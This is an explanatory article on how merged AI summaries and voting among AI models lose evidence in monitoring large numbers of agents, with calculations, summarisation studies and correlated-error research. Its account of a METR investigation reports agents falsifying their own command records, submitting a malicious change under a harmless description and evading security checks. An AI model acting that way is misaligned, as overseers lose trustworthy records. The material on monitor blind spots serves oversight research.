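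This assumes that every leak has the same chance of being kept at every step, regardless of what happened before. In practice, some leaks are more conspicuous than others. If there are five equally common kinds of leak, and all three nodes run on one model that always keeps four kinds and always drops the fifth, each node still keeps 80 percent of leaks, averaged over all five kinds. But 80 percent of leaks now reach the overseer instead of 51 percent, because those that survive the first step survive them all. The overseer never sees the fifth kind, however often it happens. The share that reaches the overseer can also fall below r³ if rewording makes a leak less conspicuous. A first report might describe the leak as "sent confidential data to an outside server" and a second as "transferred files externally", which makes the third node much less likely to keep it.

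For the raised time limits, suppose that each agent does it independently with a probability of 4 percent, and that a node mentions it only if at least two of its ten inputs do. A first-level node then mentions it with probability

1 − 0.96¹⁰ − 10 × 0.04 × 0.96⁹ = 0.058,

so about 6 of the 100 first-level nodes do. Putting 0.058 in place of 0.04 gives 0.112 for the second level, or about 1 node in 10. One more round gives 0.31 for the top. The overseer therefore has a 31 percent chance of hearing about something that around 40 agents did, while a plain count would read about 40 in 1,000 and would usually fall between 28 and 52.

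The result is very sensitive to how common the behaviour is:

| Chance per agent | Expected count in 1,000 | First-level nodes that mention it (of 100) | Second-level nodes that mention it (of 10) | Chance that the top report mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 4% | 40 | 5.8 | 1.1 | 31% |
| 8% | 80 | 18.8 | 5.9 | 99.8% |

Under this rule, each level of merging makes a behaviour less prominent if fewer than about 2.5 percent of agents show it, and more prominent if more do. The top report therefore shows little more than whether a behaviour is common, and its readers cannot distinguish 8 percent of agents from 50.

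Where the agents sit in the tree can matter more than how many there are. Eight agents are enough to get a mention at the top if they sit in pairs, with two pairs under each of two second-level nodes. But 271 agents can go unmentioned. If all 100 agents under one second-level node raise their limits, along with 19 under each of the other nine (one full group of ten and one agent in each remaining group), the top node still receives only one mention. Real summarisers follow less rigid rules, but any node that reports "several agents did this" or reports nothing discards the number needed at the next level. Passing up counts instead of verdicts avoids the problem, at least for behaviours that somebody has thought to count.

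### Uncertainty absorption

Human organisations merged reports up a hierarchy long before AI systems did. March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958) calls it "uncertainty absorption" when people draw conclusions from evidence and pass on the conclusions without the evidence. The next person receives what looks like a fact and cannot judge how well the evidence supports it.

A merging tree can turn a narrow majority into apparent unanimity if each node reports only the majority verdict. Suppose 1,000 agents test the same software repair, and every group of ten splits six to four in favour of the verdict that it works. Each first-level node reports that the repair works. Every second-level node then receives ten identical verdicts and can accurately write that all its reports agree. The overseer reads that the repair works and that no report disagreed, although 400 agents found that it failed.

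Some absorption is unavoidable, and it is part of what overseers want from a merged report. But each node could have written "six of ten" instead of "works" while barely lengthening its report, and the overseer would then have seen the 600 to 400 split.

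## What do AI summarisers leave out or distort in practice?

The calculations on the 1,000-agent tree gave every merge node a fixed chance of keeping what matters. Language models are less consistent, and researchers disagree about how well they summarise. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) disputes the view that models have largely solved summarisation. It lists three observations behind that view: people often prefer models' summaries to human-written ones, models acting as judges also rate them higher, and they contain fewer invented statements. The paper disagrees partly because a model acting as judge may favour a text for its place in the order or because the model wrote it.

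Even if all three observations hold, they reveal little about omissions. A report on the 1,000 agents could read well and be true in every sentence without mentioning the data leak, and a judge who had not seen the raw output would have no reason to mark it down. Researchers can measure what a summary leaves out only if they know what the source contained, so most experiments use material with known answers.

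### Errors in a single summary

In a study by He and colleagues, one language model, the compressor, read a long document and a question about it, then wrote a short text. A second model, the predictor, answered the question from that text alone. He and colleagues swapped one model at a time to see which step limited the result. They tested this on patient histories, companies' annual reports and scientific papers, and used a further model to mark the answers.

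A better compressor helped far more than a better predictor. On the patient histories, a compressor with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave 60 percent higher accuracy than one from the same family with 1.5 billion. Enlarging the predictor from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters, a slightly bigger step in proportion, raised accuracy by at most 12 percent, and by at most 1 percent on the annual reports. The comparison somewhat overstates the compressor's advantage, because the 1.5-billion model is weak and has a lot of room to improve. But the result fits the data-processing inequality, since no predictor can recover a fact that the compressor dropped. It also suggests putting the better models at the bottom of a merging tree. Akay and colleagues' document-searching system does the reverse, with a cheaper model reading the documents and a more capable one writing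 the answer.

Summarising does not always reduce accuracy. With compressors of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the two-model system was 4 percentage points more accurate on the patient histories than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, working alone.

He and colleagues also sorted the compressors' errors. The compressed text contained a wrong answer in 36.3 percent of them, contained no answer in 33.3 percent, and left out details or part of the information the answer needed in 30.4 percent. Someone who had asked the question would notice a missing answer, but the other two-thirds of the errors leave a text that can pass for a complete answer. These figures are shares of the errors, not error rates, and they come from compressors that were given the question. A merge node in an oversight system may have only a general instruction, such as to report anything harmful, and would probably omit more.

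A summary's length is a poor guide to how much it contains. In the tests by He and colleagues, the larger compressors wrote up to 4.6 times less than the small ones and still conveyed more. But *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of how facts disappear when language models discuss a topic over several rounds, found that GPT-4.1 lost more facts than Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 in several settings. GPT-4.1 also wrote the shortest summaries, which the study offers only as a possible reason for the lost facts. When the models had to describe 100 news articles briefly, Gemini 3 used about 146 words on average and Qwen 3.5 about 133, while GPT-4.1 used only about 87. Replacing the model at a node of a merging tree can therefore change how much information gets through, even if the instructions stay the same.

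Known answers are expensive to collect, so He and colleagues also estimated mutual information directly. For a summary z of a document x, a language model can calculate p(z|x), the probability of writing exactly z after reading x. It can do the same for every other document in the collection. With N documents, the estimate is the average over many summaries of

log p(z|x) − log( (1/N) Σ p(z|x′) ),

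where the sum runs over all N documents x′. The result is high if a summary fits its own document much better than it fits the others. Information per token correlated strongly with how well the whole system performed, so the estimate can help a builder choose a summariser without writing test questions.

The estimate is much less useful for showing that a summary missed nothing, because it cannot exceed log N and reaches that limit as soon as the summary makes clear which document it describes. For the records of 1,000 agents, the limit is about 10 bits. A summary that identified an agent by its unusual task but left out the data leak could score all 10. Some of the larger compressors reached the limit, mainly on collections whose documents differed a lot from one another.

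### Errors that merging adds

If a merge node invents a detail, the node above it has no source text to check the detail against and may build on it. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried to reduce this problem by sending original passages up the tree. They used documents from 151 US court cases, averaging 156,000 tokens, and 194 books, averaging 133,000, with expert summaries for comparison. They cut each source into pieces of 8,000 tokens and merged the pieces' summaries level by level, as Wu and colleagues had done.

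They chose the passages by using a program trained to pick out important sentences, by searching for text that resembled the summary, or by having the model cite its sources. The passages then went to the next node alongside the summaries or in place of them.

Two of the scores matter most here, both out of 100. AlignScore estimates how well the source supports the AI summary's claims. PRISMA splits the AI summary and an expert's summary into single facts. It then combines the share of the AI summary's facts that the expert's summary supports with the share of the expert's facts that the AI summary covers. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

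| Method | Books: support from the source | Books: match with the expert | Court documents: support from the source | Court documents: match with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One summary of the whole text, cut to fit | 57.9 | 35.2 | 77.6 | 41.5 |
| Plain merging | 57.8 | 42.2 | 76.3 | 48.2 |
| Merging with important sentences alongside the summaries | 58.5 | 45.6 | 79.0 | 49.7 |
| Merging with cited passages in place of the summaries | 78.4 | 21.8 | 85.8 | 40.6 |

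Passing important sentences up alongside the summaries improved all four scores over plain merging, by 0.7 to 3.4 points. Replacing the summaries with cited passages gave by far the best support from the source but the worst match with the experts. Ou and Lapata read summaries made from passages alone and found that they focused on minor details such as casual dialogue. A builder who tested only whether a report's statements were true would have chosen this method, even though it missed much of the story.

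The evidence that merging amplifies invention is weaker. With the smaller Llama model (8 billion parameters), plain merging scored 72.9 for support on the court documents, against 79.3 for a single summary, and the gap on the books was about 5 points. With the larger model, the gaps shrank to 1.3 and 0.1 points. Scores on SummaC, another measure of support from the source, barely differed with either model. The merged summaries matched the experts' much better than the single ones did, so merging did more good than harm on these texts.

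Ou and Lapata also checked the claims in summaries of one novel against the book. With plain merging, 59.1 percent of the claims were correct, 27.3 percent contradicted the book and 13.6 percent had no basis in it. With important sentences supplied alongside, the shares were 72.7, 18.2 and 9.1 percent. These percentages fit summaries of 22 claims each, so the improvement would be three more correct claims. Such checks are rare because they take so long. Ou and Lapata cite earlier work in which annotating the summaries of a single book cost $200 to $250 and took ten hours, not counting the time to read the book.

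### Summarising summaries with current models

The models in both studies are small or old by 2026 standards. So is the one in *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of how AI systems condense their memory, but its experiment isolates the effect of repeated summarising. An agent read a long document in pieces, with twelve facts spread through it. In one version, the agent periodically replaced its notes with a new summary. In the other, it archived every piece and looked up the relevant one to answer a question. The agent recalled about 95 percent of the facts with the archive but 33 to 56 percent with repeated summaries, and it did worst when it summarised most often. The survey argues that the result does not depend on the model's size, but it tested only a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size that did so poorly as a compressor.

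Stronger models also lose information in this way. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one game, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. Each attempt earns up to five points, and a player who knows nothing about the game rarely scores well. But the rules of every game fit in a 300-character note, and models given such a note by the game's designer averaged at least 4.6 points.

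Liu compared one agent that made eight attempts and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that made one attempt each. Each agent in the chain wrote a new note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models did worse in the chain. GPT-6 Astra, for example, averaged 4.57 points over the last four attempts with full memory and 4.12 in the chain. Depending on the model, 19 to 48 percent of the gain from experience did not get through the notes.

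Two more arrangements helped Liu to find out why. These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where it lost most:

| What the agent making the attempt has | What the writer of its note had read | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A note of 300 characters | The previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note of 300 characters | The same, plus records of all earlier attempts | 3.47 |
| Records of all earlier attempts | (no note) | 4.29 |
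| Its own memory of all earlier attempts | (no note) | 4.24 |

A new agent with the complete records did as well as one that had made all the attempts itself, so changing agents did not hurt performance. Condensing the records into a note lowered performance by 0.82 points. Writing each note from the previous note instead of from the records lowered it by another 1.82 points, or 70 percent of the total loss. Both kinds of note had the same length limit, so lack of space cannot explain the second loss.

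Liu's choice of ten games probably exaggerates the effect. The chain probably did badly on some of them partly by chance, so any new run would tend to score higher. Across all 56 games, letting the writer read the records still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost, or 61 percent. Weaker models may benefit less, since GPT-5.6 Terra recovered only 40 percent of its loss on its own ten worst games.

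Liu also had a model compare the notes with a list of each game's rules. For the two strongest models, a rule that one note stated correctly appeared correctly in the next note almost 90 percent of the time. A rule missing from one note appeared in the next only about 15 percent of the time. Wrong statements were uncommon, but only 16 to 20 percent of them were corrected in the next note, and about half or more were repeated.

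The notes therefore kept conclusions fairly well but lost the observations from which somebody could have drawn new ones. According to Liu, a writer leaves out an observation, such as a single raised time limit, because its importance is not yet clear, and the next agent then cannot combine it with its own observations. A merging tree does better than Liu's chain in one respect, because a first-level node reads ten records together and can find what they have in common. But it has the same weakness for patterns that show up only across groups. The earlier calculation used one retention rate per node, which is too simple to capture this difference. A clear statement that an agent leaked data might survive three steps about 70 percent of the time, if 89 percent survive each one. Scattered hints that add up to a leak would survive much less often.

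Better instructions did not solve the problem. When Liu asked the writers to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.57, down from 1.65. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters increased the score to 3.83, probably because the longer notes had room for raw observations, but 3,000 characters brought no further gain. Better models did not solve the problem either, since the two strongest lost almost nothing on games they could work out within one or two attempts but lost the most on games that took them longer.

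Liu wrote the paper alone and has not made the code public, and the games are small and artificial. Liu does not claim that losses would be as large in real work. The remedy is also harder to apply in a large merging tree, because the top node cannot reread 10 million words before it writes. Ou and Lapata's method of sending up selected passages is a substitute that requires less reading, but it depends on choosing the right passages.

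### Which details go first

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that condensing a text removes exact numbers, edge cases and exceptions to general rules first. Its example is a summary that describes a drug as effective against several related enzymes but omits the measurements of how strongly it acts on each. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) adds rejected options, negation, units, times, and the difference between a recorded value and a missing one. Both papers reason from the purpose of summaries, which is to keep the main story, and these details are seldom part of it. In an overseer's report, though, any of them could change the decision. For example, losing a negation could turn "the agent did not send the file" into "the agent sent the file".

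A detail's position in the source may also affect whether a summary includes it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries of product reviews and news resembled the beginning of the source slightly more than the middle or the end. Average similarity to the beginning ranged from 0.83 to 0.86, and to the other parts from 0.82 to 0.84, where 1 means identical. Only 4 to 8 percent of the summaries clearly favoured the beginning over the middle. The effect is small, and the beginning of a news item often deserves the extra attention. But an agent's run usually begins with the task and the plan, and problems tend to come later.

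The table lists the main kinds of error that a merged report can contain, with an invented example of each.

| Error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A case disappears | The report does not mention the data leak |
| Lost detail | A case stays, but a number, time or condition goes | "An agent transferred files", without the destination |
| Overgeneralisation | A statement about some cases becomes one about all | "The agents raise their own time limits", when 40 of 1,000 did |
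| Lost negation or rejection | Something the agent decided against appears as something it did | "The agent deleted the test data", when it only considered doing so |
| Contradiction | The report states the opposite of what the record shows | "The transfer failed", when it succeeded |
| Invention | A statement has no basis in the record | "The owner of the data approved the transfer" |
| Miscounting | One event counts twice, or an attempt counts as a completed act | 60 raised time limits, when there were 40 |
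| Borrowed viewpoint | The agent's own justification appears as fact | "The agent shared the files for testing purposes" |

A summary can leave out events or details and still contain only true sentences. Checking its statements against the records will not reveal these omissions, so a checker has to start from the records and look for what is missing. Overgeneralisations can also pass a careless check. If a report says "the agents raise their own time limits" and links to one agent that did so, the link would seem to confirm the statement. Borrowed viewpoints, where the summary adopts an agent's own justification, are harder still to detect because the record does contain that justification.

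### The investigation at OpenAI

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. METR's unusually detailed account of their method shows that information was lost at every stage.

The investigators organised the analysis around questions, such as whether agents had deceived people and whether any had thought of alerting a human. For each question, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript, one context window at a time, and listed the entries that seemed relevant. It explained each entry, rated its importance from 1 to 5, and gave a reason for the rating. METR calls one pass over the whole collection a sweep, and the investigators ran twelve.

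An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries from each sweep and random samples of the others, and went back to some of the transcripts for context. Sometimes it had a sub-agent read a whole transcript and answer questions about it. It then wrote one or more reports on how common and how serious the behaviour was. The investigators read these reports and checked selected passages themselves.

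This design still lost a good deal of information, though it avoids some of the weaknesses of a plain merging tree. The random samples give low-rated entries a chance to be read, and the analysis agents can go back to the raw output instead of relying on a summary.

One large loss occurred before the sweeps, when the transcripts were collected. During their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. They tested this smaller collection by tracing random messages, as they later did with the full one, and could match only 3 of 15 messages about the attack to a transcript. A more detailed search by OpenAI matched 6. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the collection held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. More careful summarising could not have recovered the rest.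 For the last visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board, which filled most of the gap.

The wording of the questions caused another loss. An early sweep for deception missed that some agents had falsified the recorded results of their own commands. The investigators discovered this only in follow-up work, then ran a sweep specifically for transcript tampering and found at least 96 successful cases, in about 7 percent of the transcripts. Such tampering also limits the value of provenance, since a link to the raw output is only as reliable as the record it points to. The falsifications that METR found were small tests and easy to recognise, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

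GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was describing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description, but the analysis agent's account did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the account might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. The investigators found no sign that either analysis agent was lying, but they worry that many of the anecdotes they could not verify portray the agents too charitably or make them seem too impressive.

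Other errors were more ordinary. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A database of messages that GPT-5.6 Sol assembled from the transcripts grew to about 110,000 entries, well above the true number of messages. METR thinks most of the excess came from messages that agents had tried and failed to post, and some from duplicates. An agent told to look for anything interesting made many claims that did not hold up, but it also found real examples of conflict between agents.

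Even correct findings could be missed, because the sweeps greatly shortened the raw output but still left more than the three busy investigators could absorb. They had little time to read or use the results of three of the twelve full sweeps, which covered large joint projects, teamwork among the agents, and the evasion of security checks. They read a fourth quickly. For the evasion of security checks, they used examples from an earlier sweep of the 285 transcripts instead. At 400 words a page, a thousand pages of analysis would take one person about 27 hours to read, without any checking.

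The analysis agents were more dependable on tasks whose answers the investigators could check. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so an analysis agent wrote a program to estimate the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. The investigators tested the estimates against about 139,000 known times. Half were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent were within five minutes. METR notes that the test favours stretches with many known times, and that estimates elsewhere may be hours off. Unlike with the written accounts, the investigators knew where this method was weak.

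The investigators also showed some of the uncertainty in their results. When a model could not reliably separate two categories of messages, they combined the categories in their charts. They left about 82,000 of the message board's 1.2 million entries unclassified because they did not want to sort them by rules they trusted less. Most of these entries were probably fragments of files. On deception, METR states that the sweeps cannot rule out much stronger examples, especially if these occurred only a few times. Such a search could miss a single severe case, like the data leak among the 1,000 agents.

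METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. Changing the instructions helped somewhat, unlike in Liu's games, perhaps because the analysis agents could read the transcripts, while Liu's writers mostly could not read the records. But there was never enough time. If the 1,300 transcripts average one million tokens each (about 750,000 words), reading them all would take some 65,000 hours. Three people reading 12 hours a day for the six days would have covered about 1/300 of them, which supports METR's view that the work was infeasible without AI. Even so, METR is less confident in these findings than in those about simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand.

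## When does agreement among many AI systems count as evidence?

In METR's investigation, an analysis agent played down a malicious change to a Hugging Face project because other agents had approved it. People often reason the same way when several reviewers agree. A merge node can do this mechanically by taking a vote and passing up the most common answer.

Voting requires all the agents to answer the same question. Most of the 1,000 agents in the example do different jobs, so nobody could find the data leak by polling them. But if all 1,000 had tested the same software repair, a vote could help settle whether it works. A vote could also help settle whether a transfer was a leak if several monitoring programs had read the same transcript.

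### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that n voters, where n is odd, choose between two answers, and each picks the right one with probability p. If they err independently, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2 and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is above one half, P approaches 1 as n grows. With p at 60 percent, a majority of three voters is right 65 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent.

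The theorem therefore mainly requires that voters do better than chance and err independently. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be wrong. *Bridging Dependence* (2026), a paper on how voters influence one another, lists further assumptions in the original version, such as equal competence and exactly two options. Of all these conditions, independence is the hardest for AI systems to meet.

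If AI systems err independently, even a narrow majority can be strong evidence. When two answers are equally likely beforehand and each system is right with probability p, the odds that the majority is right are (p/(1 − p))ᵐ to 1, where m is the margin in votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. If they split eight to six, the majority has an 84.5 percent chance of being right.

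In the software repair example, 600 agents found that the repair works and 400 found that it fails. If each agent is right 60 percent of the time, the formula gives odds of about 10³⁵ to 1 in favour of the majority. Those odds are absurdly high, since the agents may share a model, a set of tests and a mistaken idea of what the repair should do.

### How correlation shrinks a vote

The correlation ρ between two agents' errors is 0 if knowing that one erred says nothing about the other, and 1 if they always err together. For n agents with the same p and the same ρ between every pair, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share that is right as

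p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Independent votes would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The correlated votes therefore vary as much as a smaller number of independent ones, called the effective number:

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Correlation ρ | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
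| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the judgements have a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 of them provide about as much evidence as five independent ones, and the last 900 add less than a fifth of one independent judgement. Even a correlation of 0.01, which few people would notice, removes more than nine-tenths of the evidence that 1,000 independent judgements would provide.

The effective number describes how much the average varies, and it is only a rough guide to how often the majority is right. Suppose all 1,000 agents copy one source on a random fifth of questions and judge independently on the rest, and that the source and each independent judgment are right 60 percent of the time. The correlation is 0.2, which gives an effective number of about five. A majority of five independent voters would be right 68 percent of the time, but the majority of these agents is right 92 percent of the time.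 An overseer therefore needs to know what causes the correlation as well as how large it is.

### Copies of one model

Copies of one model that receive the same prompt give different answers only because the model generates text partly at random. Their errors are independent on any single question, but they are correlated across questions because some questions are harder for the model than others.

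Suppose a model gives the right answer 90 percent of the time on four-fifths of a set of yes-or-no questions, and only 20 percent of the time on the remaining fifth. One copy is right 76 percent of the time. A majority vote among 1,000 copies is right on almost exactly 80 percent of the questions, and a million copies would do no better. Voting removes the model's random errors but not its systematic ones, and on the hard fifth about 800 of the 1,000 copies vote for the wrong answer. The correlation between any two copies' correctness is 0.43, so the 1,000 votes are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states the general rule that, with enough samples from one model, the vote is right on the questions where the model's most common answer is right.

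This can still be a large gain on questions with many possible answers. If a model solves a calculation correctly 30 percent of the time and its errors are spread over dozens of other numbers, the right answer will get the most votes even though most copies are wrong. An overseer's questions are often closer to yes or no, so wrong answers coincide and can outvote the right one.

Giving the copies different material makes them less alike. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three programs built on one model classified speakers in recordings of city council meetings. Each used different examples or a different stretch of the recording. They were right 84.7, 86.7 and 85.2 percent of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7 percent. If their errors had been independent, at least two of the three would have been right on about 94 percent of cases. The vote gained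 one percentage point over the best program instead of more than seven.

### Different models

Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines shared errors in two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. To keep shared knowledge out of the comparison, the study looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In the 349-model collection, the two chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In the 71-model collection, the figures were 60 and 33 percent.

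Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options seem plausible to everybody. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise the agreement rates, because models that gave the same correct answer would all be marked wrong. But neither explains why some pairs agree so much more than others. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99.8 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

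Sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by 7 percentage points in the collection of 349 models and by 2 points in the other collection. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, regardless of developer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions will agree on 82 percent of them by chance, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. Goel and colleagues' measure corrects for this:

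κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

If the two models agreed on 91 percent of questions, κ would be 0.5. The full version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

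Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors weaken a vote. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time, but the panel was right 72.0 percent of the time. The best single judge scored 71.8 percent, and on three other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, but identifying that judge required knowing the answers.

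The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and wrong on 9.1 percent of these. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was wrong 37 percent of the time when at least one judge dissented. It should have made an overseer more confident, but far from certain.

The correlation between two judges' errors was only slightly lower when the models came from different developers (0.39) than when they came from the same one (about 0.44). The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before they answered made their errors more alike.

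Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous statements that people also disagreed about. But the effective number rose only to 2.7 on questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed, and it was 2.0 on a test with fixed answers. A more serious limitation is that all three studies used short questions with a few set answers. When models read long transcripts and write free-form reports, their errors might be more independent or less. Newer models also outperform those tested, and the trend Goel and colleagues found suggests that the newer models' mistakes will be more alike.

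Correlated errors matter for a single monitor as well as for a panel. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' explanation, a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. A monitor that shares an agent's blind spot will likewise approve the resulting mistakes, so its approval adds almost no evidence beyond the agent's own confidence.

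Adding more monitors may not catch what one monitor misses. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants for a job. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have had no interview anywhere. With the models, around 20 percent had none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, so part of the agreement was justified. Similarly, though, a data leak that one monitor overlooks could get past 20 monitors.

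### Agents that confer before they vote

Agents can also lose their independence by communicating with one another. When an agent repeats what another told it, counting both votes counts the same evidence twice, a problem engineers know from sensor fusion.

But agents need to talk when each knows only part of the answer. *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams* (Engelland, 2026) describes an experiment by Liza Pavlova and Hidenori Tanaka of NTT Research. Each agent saw a small piece of a flag, and the group had to work out the country by talking. Accuracy rose up to about 16 agents and then fell as the group grew towards 128. The large groups split into camps, such as one for France and one for Peru, rather than settling on a wrong answer, because each agent heard only a few neighbours. Teams that mixed different models did better, partly because the model that was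 worst at recognising the flag was best at combining the others' reports. An overseer who sees such a split learns more about who talked to whom than about how strong the evidence is on each side.

### Weighting the votes

A majority vote ignores how reliable each agent is. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that if agents err independently, the best possible method gives each agent the weight

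ln((K − 1)x/(1 − x)),

where x is its accuracy and K is the number of possible answers, and then picks the answer with the largest total. On a yes-or-no question, an agent that is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60 percent of the time has a weight of 0.41. The better agent therefore outvotes five of the weaker ones but loses to six.

Measuring accuracy takes many questions with known answers, but Ai and colleagues' second method needs only a record of how the agents answered earlier questions. A program uses this record to calculate, for each pair of agents, how often one gives each answer when the other gives a particular answer. For a new question with two options, the program supposes that every agent had given the opposite answer and predicts from this how many votes each option would get. It then picks the option whose actual votes exceed that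 prediction by the most.

Suppose that two of four agents are always right and the other two guess. When the guessers both pick the wrong answer, a majority vote is tied. The new method predicts 1.67 votes for the right answer and 2.33 for the wrong one. Each has two votes, so the right answer wins. The method works here because the two good agents always agree with each other, while the guessers agree with nobody in particular. Ai and colleagues also used the record of agreement to estimate each agent's accuracy and weighted the votes accordingly, which gave the best results with four strong models:

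| Task | Majority vote | Weights estimated from agreement | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which of two answers people prefer | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| Exam questions with four options | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Predicting who will drop out of a health programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains over majority voting are between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which is worthwhile because the extra arithmetic takes almost no compute. With other combinations of models, including weaker ones, the gain reached 14 points.

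Neither method helps with 1,000 copies of one model. All copies have the same accuracy and so the same weight, and Ai and colleagues prove that no method can then beat a plain majority vote. Their proofs allow some questions to be harder than others but assume that agents err independently on any given question, so they don't cover agents that tend to give the same wrong answer. If the two agents that always agreed in the example did so because of a common flaw, the method would still give them more weight.

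Kohli's results suggest this risk is real. An older method that also infers reliability from agreement scored 70.7 percent on the main set of questions, below the majority vote's 72.0. Weighting judges by their true accuracy raised the score by only 0.2 points. Across four sets of questions, the stable methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. A method that used the correlations directly closed 21 percent of the gap on one set but did worse than a majority vote on another.

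### Outputs that no single query could produce

Copies of one model can be useful for something other than voting. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) study when merging the outputs of copies with different prompts gives a result that no single prompt could. Their mathematical model treats an output as a list of amounts, such as how much of each topic a text covers. The designer can reward only broad features of the output, and the AI model may be unable to produce some combinations of amounts. They prove that merging can help only through one or more of three mechanisms.

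In feasibility expansion, merging creates an output that the model cannot produce itself. For example, if the model can't write anything useful without adding some error, but different prompts lead to different errors, keeping only what two outputs have in common leaves the useful part. In support expansion, each copy covers one part of what the designer wants, and adding the outputs together covers everything. In binding-set contraction, two outputs lie at the limit of what the model can do, and merging them gives an output within the limit that the model could produce but no available prompt would elicit.

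These mechanisms are necessary for a gain, but support expansion and binding-set contraction do not guarantee one. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan derive stricter conditions that do. They also prove that if a model could produce any combination, keeping only the common part of the outputs would never help, although adding outputs together still could.

One experiment illustrated support expansion with lists of papers generated by GPT-4o-mini. The goal was a list covering both complexity theory and macroeconomics, but the prompts could name only the broader fields of computer science theory and economics. Joining the lists from two prompts gave 43 percent complexity theory and 47 percent macroeconomics. The closest any single prompt came was 74 percent complexity theory and no macroeconomics. A prompt that named the two narrower topics produced both without merging, so merging helped here because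 the prompts were restricted.

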